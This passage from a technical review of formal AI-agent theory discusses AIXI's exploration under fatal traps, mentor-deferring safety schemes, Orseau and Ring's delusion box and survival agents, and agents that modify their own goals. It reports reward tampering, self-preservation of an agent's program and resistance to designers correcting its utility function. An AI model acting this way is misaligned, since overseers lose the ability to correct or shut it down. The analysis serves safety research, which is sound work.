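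Some disagreement remains. Eruptions affect how many people will ever live, and on some theories of how people should reason about their own place in the world, that number affects the odds. Thomas expects this to be controversial, and argues that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on it. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still holds that survival bias hides part of the natural risk. On this view, the bias shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, but also makes it more likely that a catastrophe is overdue and that small human actions could trigger it.

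AIXI is defined to compare environments by the probability they give to its own percepts, with no extra weight for environments that contain more observers. So its evidence is that this particular history continued, not merely that some agent survived. That continuation was less likely under μ than under μ_norm, and Thomas's argument supports treating it as evidence.

### A correct update with a false result

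If 1,000 agents start in the environment with a 1% risk of death per step and 1,000 start in its normalised version, about 366 of the first group and all of the second are alive after 100 steps. About 27% of the survivors are then in the risky environment, and a surviving agent that started with equal priors assigns that environment the same probability. Its update is correct if its prior matches how common the two environments are.

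If all 2,000 agents are in the risky environment, about 732 survive 100 steps, and every survivor underestimates its risk. More experience normally corrects a Bayesian agent whose model class contains the truth, but here it makes the error worse. The survivors are wrong only about whether they will receive another percept. Their other predictions remain good, because μ and μ_norm give the percepts the same relative probabilities.

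The agent would not have wanted to reason differently. A debate about Russian roulette in the comments on *Anthropically Blind* illustrates why. A player may play two rounds with a revolver that holds one bullet and has an unknown number of chambers. Surviving the first round shows that there is more than one chamber, and it can also change the odds among the remaining possibilities, though one commenter claims it teaches only the former. If two and six chambers are equally likely, and the player spins the cylinder before each round, survival lowers the probability of two chambers from 1/2 to 3/8 and the risk of the next round from 33% to 29%. But a player who plans both rounds in advance plans the second on the assumption of surviving the first, so surviving gives no reason to change the plan. Likewise, AIXI's policy specifies from the start what it will do after surviving 1,380 steps, and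 already accounts for the futures in which it dies before then.

This consistency does not protect the agent if it really is in the risky environment. Suppose it has taken an action with a 1% risk of death so often that it no longer believes in the risk. The action gives a reward of 0.505 each time and a safe alternative gives 0.5, so the agent prefers the risky action. If each discount weight is 0.99 times the one before, always taking the risky action has a true value of about 0.25, so the agent gives up about half of the value it could have had.

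## Exploring when a mistake can be fatal

An agent can often find out whether an action is fatal only by trying it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the simplest case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. No learning rule can guarantee a high reward here, because the agent can't undo a wrong choice.

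Death is an extreme kind of trap. Learning guarantees that rule out traps usually do so by assuming that the agent periodically returns to its starting state, or that it can get from any state to any other. Then the agent can try every action often enough to learn its effects, because later rewards make up for early losses. If there are traps, the agent may lose everything it would have earned later by trying an action once. An agent can therefore go wrong by exploring too little or too much.

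### A prior that makes every deviation look fatal

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that expecting a trap can stop AIXI from exploring at all. Under its "dogmatic prior", AIXI believes that departing from a chosen policy π will almost certainly lead to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. Hell is a death-state with a reward of 0, so the proof would also work if the environment stopped producing percepts instead.

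Their Theorem 7 applies when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any computable policy π, universal mixture ξ and positive number ε, there is another universal mixture ξ′ under which π's next action is the only optimal one whenever the agent has followed π so far and continuing with π has a value above ε under ξ.

To build ξ′, Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that copies ξ for as long as the agent follows π and sends it to hell at the first deviation. They then mix the two:

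ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The mixture ξ′ is still universal, because every candidate environment keeps a positive weight. While the agent follows π, every percept has the same probability under ν as under ξ, so the posterior weight of ν stays at 1/(1+ε) and that of ξ at ε/(1+ε). Following π has the same value in both. Deviating is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its value under ξ′ is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε.

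With ε = 0.1, the agent is about 91% sure that a deviation leads to hell, so no deviation can have an expected value above 0.091. It keeps following π as long as the expected value of π is above 0.1, even if another policy would earn 1 at every step. An agent that repeatedly takes a risk and survives comes to doubt the risk, but surviving under π does not weaken the belief that deviating leads to hell, because following π is no more dangerous in ν than in ξ.

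The policy π can be very poor. If an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and π gets only every third bit right, a dogmatic AIXI does worse than random guessing. When choosing between several slot machines, it can stay forever with any machine that has a positive expected reward.

This effect depends on death being worth the minimum reward. If rewards instead lie between −1 and 0, and ν stops at the first deviation rather than leading to hell, deviating is worth at least −ε/(1+ε). The belief in ν that kept the agent following π then makes it abandon π whenever it expects a value below −ε from it.

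### How much depends on the prior

Leike and Hutter attribute such failures to "unlucky or adversarial" choices of the universal Turing machine that defines the prior. They regard the machine behind the dogmatic prior as unnatural, but it is hard to say exactly what makes it so. One test is whether two machines can imitate each other using short translation programs. The dogmatic machine needs only about −log₂ ε extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary one needs a description of π and ε, but that is also short if π is a simple rule such as "always do nothing". The test therefore excludes complicated dogmas more effectively than simple ones. It also requires choosing a reference machine.

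A smaller class of environments doesn't necessarily help. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the theorem to classes that do not contain the mixture itself. It pairs each environment with another that behaves identically while the agent follows π but sends the agent to hell if it deviates, and the prior gives this second environment much more weight than the original.

A better prior would not fully solve AIXI's failure to become optimal, although *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* attributes that failure to bad choices of the prior. No Bayesian agent with a fixed prior learns to act optimally, even on average, in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau's proof of this, which Lattimore and Hutter report in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), shows that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

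In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) illustrate this with an example that has no traps. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that this step never comes, and spreads the rest over the possible steps, with more on earlier ones. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

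At the start, trying action 1 once is worth about 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. If it tries action 1 at step 100 and receives 0, its belief that action 1 will never start giving reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent gives up for good, even though it sees no risk of hell and a failed attempt would have lost it only a single reward of 0.5. If action 1 starts giving reward at step 1,000, the agent misses half of the available reward from then on.

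### Asymptotic optimality

One response is to require that an agent eventually perform well in whatever environment it is in. Lattimore and Hutter define two versions of this requirement. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in a class, the gap between the best possible value and the value of its policy goes to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps on which it makes them goes to zero.

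Both definitions calculate the best possible value from the history the agent has actually reached. An agent that has entered hell therefore counts as optimal, because every policy has the same value there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is unavoidable for agents that learn in environments with traps.

They also prove that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments if the discount weights are computable. Their proof covers only policies that choose actions without randomness. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, later achieved strong asymptotic optimality with an agent called Inq, which explores at random times and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. The guarantee requires a bounded horizon, so the number of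 future steps that matter to the agent cannot grow without limit. Other agents satisfy the weak version. One uses Thompson sampling, in which it repeatedly draws an environment at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues prove that optimality seriously harms agents of this kind. Their first assumption, "No Heaven", is that the value of the agent's policy in the true environment does not approach 1, the highest possible value. They call an event "accessible infinitely often" if a situation that a program can recognise keeps recurring, and following a fixed computable policy for k steps from that situation would cause the event with probability at least ε. The values of k and ε must be the same each time.

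Their Theorem 1 states that if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability one any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. When the event is the agent's destruction, they call the second outcome incapacitation.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has endless opportunities to press a red button but presses it only three times. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until the fourth press and gives a reward of 1 forever afterwards. This environment is computable, so the agent must become optimal in it too. Since the agent never presses the button a fourth time, its experience is the same in both environments. But in the second one, pressing the button has a value of 1 at every opportunity, while the value of the agent's policy does not approach 1, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The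 agent must therefore press the button infinitely often. Induction extends the argument from single actions to computable policies followed for any finite number of steps.

Suppose one of these policies has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent carries it out. The chance of surviving 500 separate attempts is then at most 0.7%, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. The agent presses the button even if it considers it extremely unlikely that this leads to heaven, because it must become optimal in every computable environment, however improbable.

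Theorem 2 gives a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. These agents can neglect opportunities that become increasingly rare, so the theorem covers only situations that recur with a positive long-run frequency.

Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. Because the theorems hold for any event, readers can choose their own definition, such as a reward of 0 forever or percepts that no longer depend on the agent's actions. The histories in these theorems never end, so an environment with semimeasure loss must be converted into one with a death-state before the theorems apply.

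The theorems do not establish which outcome will occur, or when. An agent locked in a padded room counts as incapacitated, and the theorem holds trivially in a world where nothing could ever have killed the agent. But a fence around a cliff does not make the fall inaccessible if the agent can always take the fence down in a fixed number of steps. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it became unable to destroy itself. That seems right for a robot that can move freely, but not for a program that only plays chess.

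Some recent agents explore even less selectively. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes repairing Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts the values of its own actions, by making it take random actions at a fixed rate. This guarantees that the agent is near-optimal. But if every action always has at least a fixed chance of being chosen, the agent will try every finite sequence of actions from any situation that keeps recurring, so it will be destroyed or incapacitated whether or not there is a heaven.

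Cohen and colleagues consider AIXI's tendency to stop exploring reasonable, given their theorems. One of them wondered as a child whether people could fly if they jumped from high enough, and was bothered that there was no safe way to find out.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human or an existing program that people trust. At each step, Mentee either maximises expected reward under its current beliefs or lets the mentor choose the action. Mentee is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more about the environment and the mentor's policy.

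If Mentee's horizon is bounded, its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and in the long run its policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's. The first result holds because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so the amount it expects to learn cannot stay substantial forever. The second holds because its predictions about what would happen under the mentor's policy then become accurate, and those predictions would show it if its own policy were worse.

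Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee received more reward, averaged over 20 runs, than Inq, two other exploring agents and the mentor itself. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

The mentor needs to avoid dangerous actions but does not have to recognise them. This is an advantage over having a supervisor block bad actions, because a person who would never carry out a complicated fatal sequence may still fail to see the danger when an agent begins it. Mentee's exploration is safe, but it may still take a fatal action while maximising reward if it generalises badly. Its performance guarantee also compares its policy with the mentor's only from the history Mentee has reached, so the guarantee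 still holds if Mentee falls into a trap.

### Pessimism about anything new

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) also protect the agent when it chooses its own actions. Their agent selects environments in descending order of posterior weight until they cover a fraction β of the total weight. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments. It defers to a mentor if that value is 0, and sometimes when it thinks the mentor might do much better.

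The safety guarantee uses the same device as the dogmatic prior, this time on purpose. Let E be an event that has never happened. For the true environment μ, there is a twin μ_E that is identical until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until then, experience cannot change the odds between the two. If β is high enough to keep μ_E among the environments the agent considers, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or defers. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause E is at least

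1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of the twin. If this weight is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be one in a hundred million. The designers do not have to describe E, but some program must be able to recognise it within set limits on time and memory.

This agent also matches its mentor in the long run and defers to the mentor with a probability that goes to zero. It can improve on the mentor's choices instead of only imitating them. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, and one gives twice the reward of the other, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. Its main drawback is that it is computationally tractable only for very simple classes of environments.

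In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar effect by widening the range of rewards the agent considers possible. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L, for some large L. The agent maximises ordinary expected reward, and hands control to a mentor whenever its best available value falls to −1 or below. If it assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 1,000, a probability of 0.2% is therefore enough to make it hand over control.

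This agent always sees its rewards as close to the best possible, so it has little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose. Cohen and colleagues had remarked that rewards close to the maximum would allow an agent to stop exploring, but this would almost freeze its policy. Ebtekar and Cohen avoid this by letting mentors take over at random times, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t. They prove that the agent nearly matches or beats its best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps.

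They also prove that the agent's own policy is never the first to trigger an event E if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. Each extra bit in the description of a catastrophe therefore doubles the L required. The bound on the expected number of safety overrides grows in proportion to L. The agent avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones, so it may never achieve results that are simple to describe but that its mentors cannot achieve. It could also build a successor without these restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

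None of these ideal agents is practical to run, and their guarantees may not carry over to approximations. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, considers a predictor that is close to the ideal mixture on average over its training data. Its error can be concentrated after actions that are rare in the training data, or in environments with low prior weight w, where the worst-case error grows in proportion to 1/w. The training objective does not constrain predictions on histories that never occur in training, and these are likely to include histories with fatal actions. Suwandi also gives a counterexample in which an approximate agent agrees with the ideal one about when to defer but still fails to avoid the event. The analysis assumes probabilities that sum to one, and Suwandi notes that extending it to semimeasures would require choosing an interpretation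 of the missing probability.

### Counting the cost of a trap

The guarantees for Mentee, the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs all measure performance from whatever state the agent has reached. Plaut and colleagues use a stricter standard. They compare the agent's total reward with what its mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so everything the agent loses by falling into a trap counts against it. Their algorithm asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar states. Its regret (the total shortfall in reward) and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the average of each per step goes to zero. They believe this is the first such result for environments with traps and infinitely many states.

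The result assumes that the algorithm can measure the distance between states and that what the mentor does in one state is a good guide to nearby ones. AIXI's environments need not have this structure. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of dimensions n needed to describe a state increases, because the bound on regret after T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten dimensions, halving the bound on average regret takes about four million times as many steps.

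*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives the agent no mentor but lets it abstain from acting. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a cautious agent's average regret can still go to zero. This is impossible if every input is far from anything familiar, because the agent has no safe place to start exploring. The approach also requires abstaining to be safe. For AIXI, waiting is just another action, and it is fatal in some of the environments AIXI considers.

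## Agents built to survive and agents built to maximise reward

In the results so far, an agent dies when its percepts stop or when its actions no longer have any effect. Its program is outside the environment, so nothing that happens there can change it. But a real agent's program runs on a machine in the world, and someone could delete or replace it while the machine keeps receiving percepts. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied this kind of death in two papers in 2011. They compared agents that maximise reward with agents that have other goals, including one whose only goal is to keep its own program intact.

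### Four goals and a tempting offer

Orseau and Ring start from an agent like AIXI and replace its reward with a utility function of the history so far. For the reward maximiser, the utility at each step is the latest reward. A goal-seeking agent has a utility of 1 at the step when its observations show that it has reached its goal. It can receive this utility only once, and each step of delay halves the utility's value. A prediction-seeking agent has a utility of 1 whenever it predicts its next observation correctly.

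A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate environments as it can. Its utility is −ρ(h) at a chosen future step, where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environments that fit the history h. Suppose there are four candidates with a weight of 1/4 each. One action leads to the same observation in all four, so ρ(h) stays at 1. Another leads to a different observation in each, and the agent takes this action because it leaves a single candidate and lowers ρ(h) to 1/4.

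In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let each agent rewrite its own program. The environment can read the program but cannot change it. However, it can influence the agent by rewarding it for having a particular program. Orseau and Ring call one such offer the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can get a larger reward than it could in any other way, but only if it makes itself unable to do anything except some default action from then on.

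A reward maximiser accepts the offer to become a simpleton if it expects more reward that way. For example, it accepts if it would earn 0.6 per step by keeping its current program and is certain that the environment will give a simpleton 0.9. Percepts keep arriving, so there is no semimeasure loss, and the agent's utility function does not depend on which program receives the reward. But the offer may be false, and a simpleton can't reverse the change. If a simpleton would then receive only 0.1 per step, the agent should accept only if it gives the offer a probability above 0.625 of being true.

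Whether the other agents accept the offer depends on their utility functions. The goal-seeker accepts if the environment will achieve its goal sooner than it could itself. The knowledge-seeker accepts if the environment provides data that it cannot get any other way. The prediction-seeker is harder to persuade, because a good predictor makes only a limited number of errors in a computable environment, roughly as many as there are bits in the environment's program, so the environment can offer little improvement. An agent that values only its original program refuses any offer, because the simpleton is a different program.

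### The delusion box

The second paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), gives the agent control over its own inputs. It places a device called a delusion box between the agent and the rest of the world, which it calls the inner environment. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action and a small program for the box to run. The box applies this program to the observation from the inner environment and passes the result to the agent. At first the box leaves observations unchanged. The box stands for any shortcut that lets an agent alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that gives out rewards.

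For a reward maximiser the best program is obvious: set the reward to 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau calculate how sure the agent must be that the box exists before it tries this. Let P be the probability that it gives to the box, and let r̄ be the average reward per step that it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. An agent that tries to use the box receives 1 per step if the box is there and at worst 0 if it isn't, so trying is worth at least P. An agent that leaves the box alone receives r̄ if the box is there and at best 1 if it isn't, so abstaining is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P). The agent will certainly use the box once

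P > Pr̄ + (1 − P), or equivalently P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is 2/3. It rises to about 0.91 if r̄ is 0.9, since an agent that is already doing well has less to gain.

The agent will switch by this point at the latest, because the calculation assumes the worst outcome from trying and the best from abstaining. If trying to program a box that doesn't exist did no harm, any positive P would be enough. The argument also assumes that the agent has explored enough for P to reach the threshold, but a Bayesian agent may stop exploring before it learns that the box exists.

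The goal-seeking agent judges success by its observations, so it can program the box to show that it has succeeded. If the shortest convincing sequence of observations takes 3 steps and real success takes 10, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to output something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros. It makes fewer errors in learning that the box exists than in learning how the whole inner environment works, so it finds the shortcut first.

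The reward maximiser can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of its observation unchanged, so it still sees the world. The other two agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer see it.

The box is of little use to a knowledge-seeker. The agent wrote the box's program, so it learns nothing new from the output. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that an agent can fake rewards by manipulating its environment but can't fake knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put there. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeker will not use the box consistently.

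### An agent that values only its own program

Nothing in this set-up can hurt the agent. Ring and Orseau next allow the environment to write the agent's program as well as read it. At each step, the agent proposes the program that should run next, and the environment returns an observation and the program that will actually run. A separate, infinitely fast device runs that program, but in the later paper *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), the environment runs it.

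The survival agent gets a utility of 1 at each step where its program is identical to the original, and 0 otherwise. It plans over the same number of future steps as the reward maximiser. Its goal resembles a long expected discounted lifetime, except that a dead agent can come back. If something deletes the program and later restores it, the agent loses only the steps in between. Its utility depends only on the program, so a sealed vault would be as good as anywhere else, provided the vault was safe.

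Ring and Orseau argue in their Statement 5 that an agent whose only goal is survival stops exploring in some environments. They describe an environment with two actions, where action 1 is harmless and action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step, after which the environment restores it. The agent loses one unit of utility each time it uses action 0, just as AIXI loses some reward when it wastes an action, so the argument about AIXI applies here too. Once the agent is confident enough that the environment works this way, it never tries action 0 again. But the true environment may behave this way only until the agent's last attempt. After that, action 0 might have opened a shelter against some later deletion, and the agent would never find out.

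### When a reward maximiser becomes a survival agent

By Statement 6, a reward maximiser with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue for this in a special case with several conditions:

- Both agents know the true environment from the start, so neither has anything to learn.
- The box always works. The agent can set its reward to 1 at every step, and the inner environment has no access to the box's program.
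- Only two programs can ever run. One is the original, and the other is a simpleton that takes the same action at every step, keeps itself installed and makes the box output a reward of 0.
- Faking the reward costs no information, because the observation has room for everything that the inner environment sends, including the true reward.
- Both agents plan equally far ahead.

Under these conditions, the original program sets the reward to 1 while it is running, since otherwise it would not be optimal. If the reward is below 1, the simpleton must be running, and then the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original program is in place, which is what the survival agent's utility function measures. The reward lags this utility by one step, because it depends on the program that was running just before. In effect, the reward maximiser plans one step less far ahead, which hardly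 matters over a long horizon.

The condition on the simpleton's reward can be relaxed. Let T be the expected share of future steps at which the original program is in place, and let the simpleton receive a reward of s instead of 0. The reward maximiser's average reward per step is then

T + s(1 − T) = s + (1 − s)T

For any s below 1, the best policy is the one with the largest T, so the agent still acts to survive. At s = 1 it has no preference between policies. The second case could easily happen in practice. If the box keeps its last setting after someone deletes the agent, the rewards of 1 continue and the agent loses no reward by being deleted.

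The box also changes how the agent treats risk. Without it, an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 may accept an 80% chance of immediate death for a large enough reward. An agent that uses the box already receives the highest possible reward, so it will accept even a small risk to its program only to avoid a larger one.

Lowering every reward by 1 does not make this agent seek death, although it can have that effect when death means an end to percepts. The simpleton keeps receiving percepts, so its rewards fall too. Life with the box is then worth 0 per step and life as a simpleton −1, so the agent still protects its program. If the agent could end the interaction altogether, that would also be worth 0, and it would be indifferent between ending it and staying alive with the box.

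Ring and Orseau conclude more broadly that optimal reward maximisers in the real world can "under reasonable circumstances" behave precisely like survival agents. They also think it reasonable to assume that learning agents will behave alike in the limit. They present all this as statements and arguments more than as theorems and proofs, and Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, remarks that their arguments about the delusion box, though written formally, are not complete proofs. The special case is convincing, but the extension to learning agents is weaker because both agents can stop exploring, possibly at different points and with different beliefs about what is dangerous.

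### What the other agents need survival for

Once its program is at risk, the goal-seeking agent faces a conflict, because using the box blinds it to threats. Ring and Orseau expect one of two outcomes. The agent may first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box for long enough to fake its success. Or it may pursue the real goal, if that isn't too dangerous.

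They conclude that this agent, too, becomes a mere survival agent. That seems too strong for a goal that can be reached only once. After receiving the 3 steps of fabricated evidence, the agent has all the utility it can ever collect, and losing its program afterwards does not reduce that utility. It needs safety for 3 steps, while the reward maximiser needs it for as long as it can plan ahead.

For the prediction-seeker, Ring and Orseau use a different simpleton, one that sets the box to pass the inner environment's output through unchanged. Becoming this simpleton would move the agent from a stream it can predict perfectly to a complex world where it makes many errors, so it has a reason to protect its program. They call this a cruel dilemma because the agent must look at the world to stay alive, and looking leads to prediction errors. How much the agent would lose depends on its horizon.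 If the environment's program is 1,000 bits long and the agent's predictions still count after it becomes a simpleton, it will make roughly 1,000 errors in total, which is only 0.1% of its utility over a million steps.

A prediction-seeker might prefer some kinds of death, because in a death-state the same percept arrives for ever and is easy to predict. Orseau mentions this danger to Muehlhauser when discussing a common misreading of knowledge-seeking. An agent that wanted only to predict every possible future could jump into a trap where all observations are the same whatever it does. A true knowledge-seeker gives no value to such a trap, because it would learn nothing there.

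By Statement 7, the knowledge-seeker does not reduce to a survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue this using a simpler agent, which has a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. If a modified agent receives only predictable zeros, it is never surprised, so this agent needs its original program to gain any utility. But keeping the program isn't sufficient, since an intact agent in a predictable place isn't surprised either. (The printed argument reverses the two implications.) The survival agent would stay for ever in a safe room that it had finished exploring, while the knowledge-seeker would leave and accept some danger to its program if there was enough to learn outside.

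| Agent | Use of the delusion box | Why it protects its program |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | Sets the reward to 1 and goes on watching the world | To keep the reward at 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Fabricates evidence of success | To last until the evidence arrives |
| Prediction-seeking | Replaces its observations with a predictable sequence | To keep unpredictable observations out |
| Knowledge-seeking | Does not use it consistently | To go on learning |
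| Survival | Avoids it, unless not using it is dangerous | The program is the goal |

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it alone behaves as its designers intended. But the 2011 version is seriously limited because it works only in deterministic environments. Orseau told Muehlhauser that it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter then developed a version for all computable random environments that doesn't have this problem. Still, designers seldom want a machine to be curious for its own sake. Hibbard objects that knowledge-seekers have a very specialised utility function, and looks for a remedy that would work for agents with other purposes.

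Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from the agent's model of the world, which it infers from its observations and actions, rather than from the observations alone. In one example, the agent can observe a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then resets at random. The agent scores a point whenever its previous action matches the switch. If it watches the switch, it can predict three positions out of four and guess the fourth correctly half the time, so it averages 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it does better by leaving them alone. Hibbard offers two worked examples but no general proof. The designers must also describe the switch well enough for the agent to find it in its own model. If the world is deterministic and the agent has learned it completely, the agent no longer has any reason to keep observing it.

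An environment might harm an agent by tampering with its memory, even if its program stays intact. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, consider an agent that checks its remembered history for actions it would never have taken, which would prove the history false. They argue that an environment can nevertheless rewrite the memory of a reward maximiser or a prediction-seeker infinitely often without leaving such evidence, because in some environments these agents settle into computable behaviour that a false history can reproduce. A knowledge-seeker never becomes predictable in this way, so they argue that an environment can make only finitely many undetected changes to its memory. They acknowledge a gap in the argument, since some simple transformation of a real history might still produce a convincing fake. The survival agent's utility function ignores memory tampering,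 so the agent would count itself alive even if all its memories were replaced.

### Agents that can change their own goals

An agent that can edit its program might also edit its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study when it would want to. In their model, each action can include a choice of the policy or the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. They compare three ways of evaluating the future:

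- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function that it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, and assumes that it will continue to follow its present policy whatever changes it makes.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts how its modified self will act.

The running example is a system that plays chess through a text interface, where a bug lets one command replace the system's utility function with a constant 1. The hedonistic agent enters the command because every position will then count as a perfect success (Theorem 14). The ignorant agent is indifferent because it doesn't foresee any effect on its moves, and it may damage itself by accident (Theorem 15). The realistic agent refuses because it foresees that its future self would stop trying to win, and it still judges that future by the number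 of games won.

If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also chooses optimal actions, judged by the original utility function (Theorem 16). This holds only on-sequence, meaning for histories that actually occur, so the agent may adopt a policy that would act badly after other histories. Hibbard had already proved that some optimal policy never modifies itself, provided the agent changes only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues show that all optimal policies keep choosing optimal actions on-sequence, however the agent breaks ties.

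Everitt and colleagues warn that a hedonistic agent might end up caring only about surviving to enjoy its deluded utility, though it might also not care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open which to expect, but the recursive value function suggests that it depends on whether the percepts can stop and on the highest possible utility. In their model the percepts never stop, so an agent with a constant utility of 1 gets the same value from every policy and has no reason to protect itself. If the percepts can stop and the missing steps count as 0, each policy's value at a utility of 1 per step is the agent's expected discounted lifetime, and the agent becomes a survival agent. If the highest possible utility is 0, as when the range is −1 to 0, being alive is worth the same as being dead, and the agent is again indifferent.

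Realistic evaluation does not protect an agent from the delusion box or the Simpleton Gambit. Theorem 16 concerns changes to the utility function and the policy, while the box changes the percepts that the utility function takes as input. A realistic agent whose original utility is its reward will keep that utility function and use the box to set its reward to 1. The theorem also assumes that percepts do not depend on the agent's self-modifications, but in the gambit the environment reads the agent's program and sets the reward accordingly. Orseau and Ring's agents evaluate the future in the realistic way, and the reward maximiser still turns itself into a simpleton because doing so brings the most reward by its current standard, so an agent can preserve its goal while giving up its program.

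Realistic agents also have drawbacks. A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its original utility function. It may also remove any random exploration they added, since such exploration lowers expected utility somewhat.

### Empowerment

A more recent line of work gives agents a drive to keep their options open. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures how much control an agent has over what happens next. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) defines it as the channel capacity between a sequence of the agent's actions and the state that results. This is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's choice of actions could carry into that state:

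empowerment = max I(actions; resulting state)

where I is mutual information and the maximum runs over all ways of choosing the actions at random. If every action has a definite effect, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states that the agent can bring about. An agent that can reach eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits.

In a death-state only one outcome is possible, so empowerment is 0. An agent that maximised empowerment alone would avoid death-states whatever their reward. It would also leave the sealed vault that suits a survival agent. However, empowerment depends only on the outcomes that the available actions could produce, whichever program chooses among them. The agent would therefore have no reason to preserve its own program unless a replacement would lead to states with fewer options.

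In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that universal agents already seek power partly for its own sake, and not only as a means to later reward. They work with Self-AIXI, the self-predicting agent from *Self-Predictive Universal AI* by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues. They add a term that pulls the agent's predictions of its own actions towards the optimal policy, and they interpret this term as part of an empowerment bonus.

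In their central formula, variational empowerment, an estimate that never exceeds the true value, equals the mutual information minus the gap between the agent's predictions and the optimal policy. Learning closes the gap, and from this they conclude that AIXI maximises empowerment. This doesn't seem to follow, because closing the gap makes the estimate accurate but doesn't lead the agent to places where the mutual information is larger. If the best reward lies at the end of a corridor with no other exits, Self-AIXI learns to go there, and the gap still closes.

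Hayashi and Takahashi define empowerment as the influence of actions on the resulting history, which includes the agent's own actions. Read literally, this definition gives an agent in a death-state as much empowerment as any other, because different actions still produce different histories. The measure would have to use percepts alone to reflect the loss of control.

Hayashi and Takahashi illustrate the drive with an agent choosing between a region with many possible actions and one with few, where both offer the same short-term reward. They suggest that an agent interested only in reward might be indifferent. But if the extra options are likely to bring more reward later, an ordinary reward maximiser that plans far enough ahead already prefers them. The two kinds of agent differ only when the extra options have no later use. Hayashi and Takahashi also state that Self-AIXI eventually performs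 as well as AIXI. In the long run, then, a preference for options could do little more than break ties between policies with equal reward.

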